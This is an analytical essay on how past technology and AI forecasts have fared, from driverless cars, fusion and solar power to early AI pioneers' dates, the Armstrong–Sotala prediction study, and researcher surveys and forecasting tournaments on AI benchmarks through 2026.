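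Widespread use doesn't prove that a technology works. US regulators approved software for detecting breast cancer in 1998, and Medicare soon paid radiologists $7 more per mammogram for using it. By 2010, radiologists were using it to read about 74% of American mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 43 clinics in which those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. A 1998 forecast that computers would help to read most mammograms by 2010 would have been right about deployment, even though the technology did patients little good.

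### Fusion power

Fusion power plants would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan whose dates depended on how much money the government spent. The country would have a demonstration plant in 1990 under the highest of the plan's five budgets, in 1998 under the middle one, and never under the lowest. In 1980 Congress made it a national goal to have a demonstration plant running by the turn of the century, but no country has one yet.

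Spending soon fell below the lowest budget in the plan, so the conditions for the 1990 and 1998 dates were never met and, strictly speaking, the dates did not fail. The record of ITER, an international experimental reactor in France, suggests that more money would not have been enough. Its partners have spent many billions on it, but its planned start has moved from 2016 to 2034.

The most famous success also came late. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser laboratory in California, was supposed to achieve ignition by 2012. It did so on 5 December 2022, when its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule, which released 3.15 megajoules. The net energy gain reported in headlines left out the electricity drawn from the grid to power the lasers. That was about 300 megajoules, so the output was about 1% of the electricity used. The experiment showed that ignition was possible,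 but most of the work of building a power plant remained.

Private companies now give much earlier dates for fusion power than governments do. In 2014 the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it could build a prototype of a small fusion reactor within five years, but it never produced one. Helion, a start-up, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, plans a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Its test reactor was originally due in 2025, and the company later said that in 2027 it would get more energy out of the fuel than it puts in.

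The two start-ups' current dates have not yet arrived, and improvements in magnets and computing give the companies some reason to expect faster progress than in the 1970s. Helion's promise is stronger than a press release because the company agreed to pay a penalty if it fails to deliver. But nobody has yet run a fusion plant that supplies electricity, so a missed date would most likely mean that the technology still did not work.

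### Solar power

Forecasts of solar power, by contrast, were too low. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early. By the end of 2024 it had roughly 2,000 gigawatts, about eight times the projection for 2030.

Solar panels already worked in 2009, so the error was about how many would be installed. Successive editions of the agency's annual outlook showed yearly installations levelling off near their current rate, but they kept rising. Falling prices attracted buyers, and larger sales helped manufacturers cut prices further. Factories can make millions of panels and improve them with each generation, whereas a fusion developer has to build one enormous machine and learn from it before starting the next.

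The IEA's defence is that its main projections were scenarios showing what would happen under particular government policies, and that governments then adopted stronger ones. This is fair for any single edition, but it doesn't explain why the agency made the same kind of error year after year. If policy kept becoming more favourable and prices kept falling, a forecaster could have included both trends. Readers also used the figures as forecasts.

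### Do incentives make dates too early?

Companies have several reasons to announce early dates, as the driverless-car cases show. Brin spoke as the governor signed a law Google had lobbied for. Ford published its 2021 target together with plans to double its Silicon Valley staff, and an ambitious date helps attract engineers. Tesla was selling customers a self-driving feature that did not yet exist. Reisinger (2019) notes in *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* that when Musk gave his 2019 date, people were asking whether the company could meet its production goals and make money. Less than two weeks later, Tesla set out to raise about $2 billion from investors.

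These facts establish a motive. Showing that the motive changed the dates would require comparing speakers who had something to gain with those who did not, and the cases here allow only a crude comparison.

| Forecast | Error | Main reason | Speaker's interest in an early date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012: public use within five years | None to about 3 years too early | Technology not ready | Strong |
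| Ford, 2016: high-volume driverless vehicle in 2021 | At least 5 years too early | Technology not ready | Strong |
| Tesla, 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | At least 6 years too early | Technology not ready | Strong |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists in 5–10 years | Too early | Technology too narrow, then slow deployment | Weak |
| US government, 1976: fusion plant in 1990–2005 if funded | Condition not met | Too little money, technology not ready | Some, since the plan supported a budget |
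| IEA, 2009: 244 gigawatts of solar by 2030 | 14 years too late | Deployment faster than expected | None |

Hinton is the most useful comparison because he had no radiology product to sell, although he worked part-time for Google in 2016, and his date was still much too early. Enthusiasm for the technology and ignorance of the job it was supposed to replace were enough to mislead him. Some of the error in company dates probably has the same causes and would remain even if the companies had no financial stake.

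Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements about AI and automation. Six are by Musk, and only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. Because the list leaves out predictions that came true on time, it can't show how often predictions succeed or whether people with a financial interest do worse than others.

Published dates would lean early even if every company were honest. Suppose ten firms estimate when a technology will be ready, and their estimates range from five years to thirty. The firm that estimates five years starts a project and holds a press conference, while the firm that estimates thirty has nothing to announce, so the public hears mainly from the optimists. Investors strengthen this effect when they fund the company with the earliest date.

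So a company's date for an unproven product will probably be too early, but there are exceptions. Brin's ten-year prediction was right. The chip industry is a more important exception, because for years its official dates were too late.

### When a forecast helps to bring itself about

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. From the early 1990s the US semiconductor industry turned this trend into a detailed joint plan, which became an international roadmap later in the decade. It set targets for the size of chip features in each future year and listed the equipment and materials manufacturers would need to meet them.

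The plan made its own dates more likely to be met. A new generation of chips needs machines, chemicals and design software from many separate firms, and each of these takes years to develop. A supplier that is ready two years too early or too late has no customers. With a shared schedule, all the suppliers could aim for the same date. The plan also identified problems that nobody yet knew how to solve, so companies and governments could direct research money to them. Chipmakers that expected their rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it too.

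Competition even pushed the industry ahead of its roadmap. The 1994 edition predicted chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001. The 1997 edition moved the date to 1999, when manufacturers did begin producing them. Nobody can say how much of this progress the roadmap caused, because no chip industry without a roadmap existed for comparison. But the accuracy of its dates partly reflects coordination, which an outside forecaster with the same knowledge of physics could not have brought about.

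Coordination couldn't remove every obstacle. The roadmap's 2001 edition predicted that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by about 2010, but faster chips produced too much heat, and most processors stayed below 4 gigahertz. A roadmap works best when the next step is expensive but reasonably well understood. Musk's announcement of a date for robotaxis could not have the same effect, because Tesla did not know how to make the cars safe enough and no supplier had a solution to sell. AI forecasts fall somewhere between the two. If chipmakers, electricity companies and investors all prepare for much larger AI systems by a certain year, those systems become more likely to exist by then, but whether they amount to AGI depends on research whose success a schedule can't guarantee.

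## What became of earlier predictions of human-level AI?

Every date that AI's pioneers set before the mid-1970s for human-level machines has passed. People who doubt today's AGI dates often quote these old forecasts as proof that the field is always wrong about its future. The quotations need checking, because one is usually misdated and another may be invented. The people who made such forecasts were also more optimistic than many of their colleagues.

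### The pioneers' dates

The most famous set comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped to write a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a talk that the two had prepared together, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. In the published version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they made four predictions for the next ten years:

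- "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules keep it out
- a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem"
- a computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value"
- most psychological theories will be expressed as computer programs, or as descriptions in words of what such programs are like

The chess prediction came true 30 years late. IBM's Deep Blue, a vastly more powerful computer than any that existed in 1957, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out. Computers have also discovered and proved new theorems, but how late that prediction came true depends on what counts as "important", which Simon and Newell didn't define. Counting minor new results puts the date decades earlier than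 counting only proofs of famous conjectures.

Nobody can grade the music prediction, because Simon did not name the critics who would judge the music. He told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music that a competent judge found aesthetically interesting. On a generous reading, then, the prediction was nearly true when he made it. Most theories in psychology had not become computer programs by 1967, and they still have not. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the talk.

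None of the four is a prediction of human-level AI. The talk does say that in "a visible future" machines will handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but it gives no year for this. Muehlhauser (2016), a separate study of the history of AI forecasts, suggests that the pioneers cared so much about chess because some of them believed that great chess playing rested on principles common to all intelligent behaviour, so a machine that mastered chess would be close to mastering everything else. Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else, which showed that a milestone can arrive without the general ability that forecasters expected to come with it.

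Simon did give a date for something close to human-level AI when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the prediction to 1965, probably because he reprinted it in a book that year, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Muehlhauser also finds it less extreme in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as physical work in rough surroundings and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

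The context qualifies Simon's forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Even if machines could do every job, work would still be divided by comparative advantage, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary may leave the typing to him. Simon could therefore expect people to keep working and still mean that machines would be able to do all of their work by 1980.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, published more dated forecasts than anyone else in this period. The table lists them alongside Simon's and one by Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field.

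| Forecast | What would exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989, if within a century |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work | By 1980 |
| Good, 1962 | A machine able to design better machines | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by 2000 |
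| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All of these forecasts were too early. Good stated his more carefully than the others. In 1959 he estimated 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years, assuming the machine arrived within a century, which he thought likely. His ranges were still much too narrow. Between 1962 and 1970 he moved his date 16 years later, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1962.

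### The disputed Minsky quotation

Minsky's best-known forecast is much bolder than the one in the table. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. He expected the machine to reach genius level within months of that. Other researchers supposedly found this a little wishful and said they would need 15 years.

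Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Darrach was certainly careless. He misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months, though one historian says it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach and that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

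That doesn't prove that Minsky never said anything like it, and his own account of what he believed in 1970 isn't fully reliable either. He later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this estimate is from 1981. Still, a forecast of three to eight years would have been a sharp change from "within a generation", which Minsky had published only three years earlier. The 1967 statement is safer to quote, though it was also wrong. The comment about 15 years comes from the same article as the three-to-eight-year forecast and is no more reliable than the rest of it.

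### What other computer scientists expected

Most early publications on AI gave no date. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Some who did write were cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners for perhaps 15 years before machines could do such thinking alone, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

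The only survey from the period is in Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated how long it would take to build a computer with adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the results, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding:

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents |
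|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20–50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

About three quarters therefore expected a longer wait than the 20 years Simon had given in 1960. Grace (2015) observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that these respondents' predictions had not yet failed. The 50-year mark has since passed, in 2022, so only the 42% who chose the longest wait were right. The typical respondent was less optimistic than the famous pioneers but still too optimistic.

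Timing may explain part of the difference. The pioneers made their boldest statements between 1957 and 1967, and by 1972 the field had seen several years of disappointing results. A survey in 1960 might have produced earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that little is known about the method, including whether Michie ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and offered the poll only as a sample of opinion.

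After about 1973, when governments began to cut the field's funding, few experts suggested that human-level AI might arrive soon. McCarthy said in 1977 that it needed conceptual breakthroughs: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". The boom of the early 1980s was in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring orders for computers. Muehlhauser knows of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three projected when computing power would match an estimate of the brain's. The common story that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in every boom is therefore wrong about the 1980s.

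### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first large attempt to analyse such forecasts together. It used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to one year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, so Good's "1994, give or take ten years" would become 1994. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, Armstrong used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. He did not adjust the dates of people who had predicted something less than human-level AI or something well beyond it. In an earlier post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions*, he acknowledged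 that some of these choices were fairly arbitrary. "Within thirty years", for example, could be a range or a deadline.

Predictions made at about the same time often differed by 50 years, so many of them had to be badly wrong. Many also put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked the same as those of laypeople and past failures, and that expertise seemed to add nothing.

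This conclusion would have gone too far even if the labels had been right. Experts and laypeople can give similar dates because laypeople read what experts write. The comparison with failed predictions is also weak, because only old or short-term forecasts could have failed by 2012. A forecast made in 2000 that AI would take 20 years could not yet have failed, however bad it was.

The labels, however, were wrong. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Another column recorded how each person had arrived at a date. One of its eight possible entries, "expert authority", seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and laypeople who relied on an expert's opinion. That entry was given to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts and non-experts.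 Both men accepted that the finding rested on a mistake.

The error put Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, among the non-experts and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, among the experts. It put Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others in both groups, because they had given reasons for their dates on some occasions and not on others. The study had mostly compared people who explained their forecasts with people who didn't.

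### What survives the correction

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them, which is closer to the comparison he had intended.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions now look quite different, so the claim that experts and laypeople give the same answers no longer has support. People trying to build AGI expected it soonest, and people outside the field were the most likely to put it more than 75 years away. Each group is small, and the predictions can't show who was more accurate because most of the dates had not yet arrived.

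The forecasts still disagree widely, because that finding never depended on the labels. The cluster also remains, though it is weaker. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others". Some of this preference may come from taking midpoints, which turns a forecast of "ten to thirty years" into exactly 20. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a version of this collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a series of interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. People who read one another's work may settle on similar dates without separate evidence for them.

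Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical case against expert forecasts of AGI also holds up. Research on expertise suggests that people predict well when they do the same task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting AGI can do either. Armstrong and Sotala add that it is easier to predict how long hard work will take than when an insight will come. Project managers can often estimate how long a job will take, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. In a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases and again judged experts' timelines unreliable.

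Sarma and colleagues repeat the faulty claim in their 2026 review for RAND, writing that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They cite the study again when they rate specific timeline predictions as a weak signal. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human authors who checked the facts missed the error. Their main argument, that nobody can measure calibration on AGI before it arrives, doesn't depend on the claim.

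### Do forecasters expect AI just before they die?

A popular explanation for the dates forecasters give for AI's arrival is that they hope the technology will save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned this into the "Maes–Garreau law" in 2007, naming it after the researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Under the strict form of the law, people expect such a technology to arrive towards the end of their own lives.

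Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own expected lifespan. They used 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Twelve (22%) gave a date within five years of the expected death, before or after. That is close to the nine (17%) expected by chance if dates were spread evenly over the 30 years on either side of the expected death. In an earlier count of 37 predictions, six fell within the same ten-year window.

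Under a looser version of the law, people expect AI within their lifetimes. In 1961 Minsky, then 33, wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. But every healthy 30-year-old who expects AI in 20 years fits this version, whatever their reasons, so it can't be used to tell wishful thinking from an ordinary forecast.

### Optimists and early dates

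Selection better explains why published dates lean early. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) describes two selection effects. People who think AI will succeed soon are more likely to make a career of it, so experts tend to be optimists. Experts who expect AI soon also have more reason to say so publicly, and editors have more reason to publish them. Dates given by companies lean early for much the same reason.

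AI Impacts made a rough guess that the choice of career moves the median prediction about two decades earlier and that publication moves it by less than one decade. Surveying everyone on a list can largely remove the publication effect, but not the career effect if everyone on the list works in AI. Michie's respondents had all chosen to work in or near the field.

Armstrong's regrouped figures fit this account, with AGI researchers the most optimistic and outsiders the least. But the figures would look the same if AGI researchers simply knew more about how fast the field was moving. The data to 2012 can't distinguish between the two explanations, and correcting every insider's forecast for a fixed 20 years of optimism assumes that selection alone explains the difference.

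### The forecasts for 2028 and 2029

Two old forecasts look much better now than when people first heard them. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and one of Kruel's interviewees, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Kurzweil has predicted since about 1999 that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine through written conversations with both.

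Opinion has moved towards Legg's and Kurzweil's forecasts. 80,000 Hours found that every group of experts it examined had shortened its estimates and that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s. Agreement with the two men is far from complete, since the LEAP experts' median is much later, at 2050. Only the arrival of human-level AI can confirm a forecast, however much expert opinion changes.

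It is also easy to pick out successful forecasts afterwards, because with 95 predictions spread over a century or more, somebody's date will be close whenever AGI arrives. Legg and Kurzweil get attention today partly because current opinion has moved close to their dates, while few people remember the others who spoke to Kruel. Kurzweil's wider record gives only limited reason to trust his date, since graders have scored his predictions anywhere from 7% to 86%.

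Whether his forecast proves right also depends on which version of the test is used. Chatbots can already pass short versions, in which the judge has only a few minutes, but a long examination by experts would be much harder. Passing either version would not show that a machine could do most cognitive work.

Both forecasts have kept the same date, which counts in their favour. Legg's date was 17 years away when he gave it, which fits a habit of saying "about 20 years". But a forecaster with that habit would have said 2031 in 2011 and would be saying 2046 now, and Good's dates did move later in this way during the 1960s. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 as it has come closer, so the habit can't explain his forecast, although he may have kept the date out of stubbornness.

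Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Suppose that a sceptic in 2011 had given it only 5%. If it arrives in time, Legg will have given the outcome ten times the probability that the sceptic did, which would be strong evidence that he had the better view of the subject. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given the outcome 1.9 times the probability that Legg did (95% against 50%), which would be only weak evidence against Legg.

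## How have forecasts of AI progress since 2016 turned out?

Most predicted dates for AGI, including Legg's and Kurzweil's, have not arrived yet. But since 2016 forecasters have also predicted when AI would reach many smaller milestones, such as writing a good school essay or winning a medal at a mathematics contest. Enough of these forecasts can now be checked to compare groups of forecasters. Most groups expected slower progress than occurred. The main exception is AI company leaders, who tended to name dates that were too early.

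### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared the median year for each milestone with what had happened by June 2023. By his count, the researchers had predicted six milestones too late and six too early. They had correctly predicted that AI would play poker at championship level in 2019 and write a high-school history essay in 2023. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% ranges. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, though the researchers had been 90% sure that it would have by then.

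The result was slightly less balanced than Alexander suggests. Eight milestones in his table, not six, were still unachieved at the end of their median year. He also marks transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video as early successes, but marks both as not yet achieved when he grades the next survey.

That survey took place in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and about 740 researchers, most of them new. Alexander, writing in 2023, found that nine milestones had come earlier than the new median years. None could have come later, because every median year was 2024 or beyond. Eight of the nine came before the year by which the researchers had given them even a 10% chance of happening. If their probabilities had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have come that early.

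AI had already reached some of the nine milestones when the researchers answered. An AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet in 2022 the median forecast for this was 2027. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided it met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suggests that a similar group did so much worse in 2022 than in 2016 because many people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, much like the habit of putting AGI "about 20 years" away. If people in both surveys say a difficult milestone is six years away and it happens in 2023, the 2016 forecast is off by one year and the 2022 forecast by five, though both groups reasoned in the same way. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Between the surveys, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later,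 halfway between the zero years expected if people kept the same date and the six expected if they kept the same number of years away. The 2016 survey's good score may therefore be partly due to luck.

Events since 2023 have made the 2016 answers look worse, at least in mathematics. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected this in 2037. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so these forecasts were about 40 and 11 years too late. The 2016 group also expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, in 2051. AI has almost certainly done so already, about 25 years early, because the contest is easier than solving open research problems.

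In 2016, researchers' median forecast for nine other milestones that Alexander marked as unmet was 2026, so these are due now. They include writing a song that reaches the American Top 40, assembling any Lego set and outrunning the best humans over five kilometres. The last two need robots, and as of 2023 AI had not beaten researchers' forecasts for physical skills. For example, researchers had expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021.

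### A contest to predict test scores

Milestones such as "write a good essay" require a judge, while benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, produce numerical scores. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. People on the forecasting site Hypermind competed for small cash prizes and gave a probability distribution for each score.

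| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On the first two, the actual score fell outside the forecasters' 90% range. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt. Progress was slower than forecast only on the altered images.

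The large error on MATH depended partly on timing, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters would still have been far too low for the following year, when they expected 21%.

That year's result was 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he compared new forecasts that several groups had made in 2022, after the first shock. Both results fell well within the distributions he had registered in July 2022. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did, or slightly better. He ranked the AI experts from a separate tournament next, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last, because its forecasters had again missed the MMLU score completely.

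The ranking is tentative because it rests on only two benchmarks. The tournament also asked only about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants against newer Metaculus forecasts instead of real scores. At least in the first year, Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which made some forecasters look more certain than they were. But Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd predicted these scores reasonably well a year ahead once they had seen how fast the scores were rising.

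### The tournament of 2022

The separate tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology to answer 172 questions and try to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the participants had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

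| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. A single surprise, even one given a 2.3% chance, proves little. Four in the same direction are stronger evidence of forecasting error, although they are not independent tests, because improvements to the same language models raised all four results.

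The AI experts were closer on every one of these AI questions, but across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times.

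Specialists may expect more from their own field than outsiders do, which would explain both results, since their forecasts would be more accurate when the field speeds up and less accurate when it stalls. If so, the experts' better scores on AI owe as much to how fast AI progressed after 2022 as to their knowledge of the field.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend formula either. This agrees with the older studies, in which extending a measured trend was the best way to predict when something would happen. The institute cautions that many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, and that simple formulas do well on both. Participants did beat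 a sample of the educated public by a wide margin.

AI now competes with people at forecasting itself. On a podcast, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Cowen appears to have been right. In July 2026 the institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems were probably level with the superforecasters' median on its own test, though the margins of error were wide and more questions had yet to resolve.

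### The expert panel and the mathematics of 2026

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored its members' forecasts along with his own. The forecasts had underestimated progress on almost every measure of capability.

FrontierMath, for example, is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected AI to solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% at the end of 2025.

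Time horizons and revenue also reached forecast levels early. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures it mostly on software tasks. Most panelists expected the horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

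Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misjudged how low scores grow. Suppose that a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will predict 12% two years later. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 64%. (Doubling has to stop as a score nears 100%, so the method works only while scores are low.)

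The largest errors were about research mathematics. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Solutions to hundreds of other open problems followed in October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, came in November, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was probably not close.

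The researchers had expected to wait almost 30 years, but the wait lasted less than two. Their forecasts had not become more accurate as the event approached. In the 2023 survey, which VentureBeat covered in *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the median forecast was a wait of 27 years, until about 2050. A year later, the date was about four years further away. Alexander's idea that people keep predicting a wait that feels comfortable would explain this, but a different mix of respondents might too.

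LEAP's experts did better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially to solve one, by 2040. The outcome the median expert thought more likely did happen, though counting substantial help made the condition easier to meet. But the forecast didn't suggest that it would happen soon, since 60% by 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Todd himself put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

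The experts also disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of them gave a probability of at least 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, expected a quick result. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Forecasters who expected AGI soon

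A group that already believed in fast progress made better predictions about benchmarks, at least for one year. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 did. They were mostly junior people working in AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecasts:

| Measure | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
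|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Their FrontierMath forecast was almost exact. Todd, forecasting later the same year, expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than they did for the end of 2025. They overestimated progress at fixing software bugs, partly because scores on that task had already been rising steeply.

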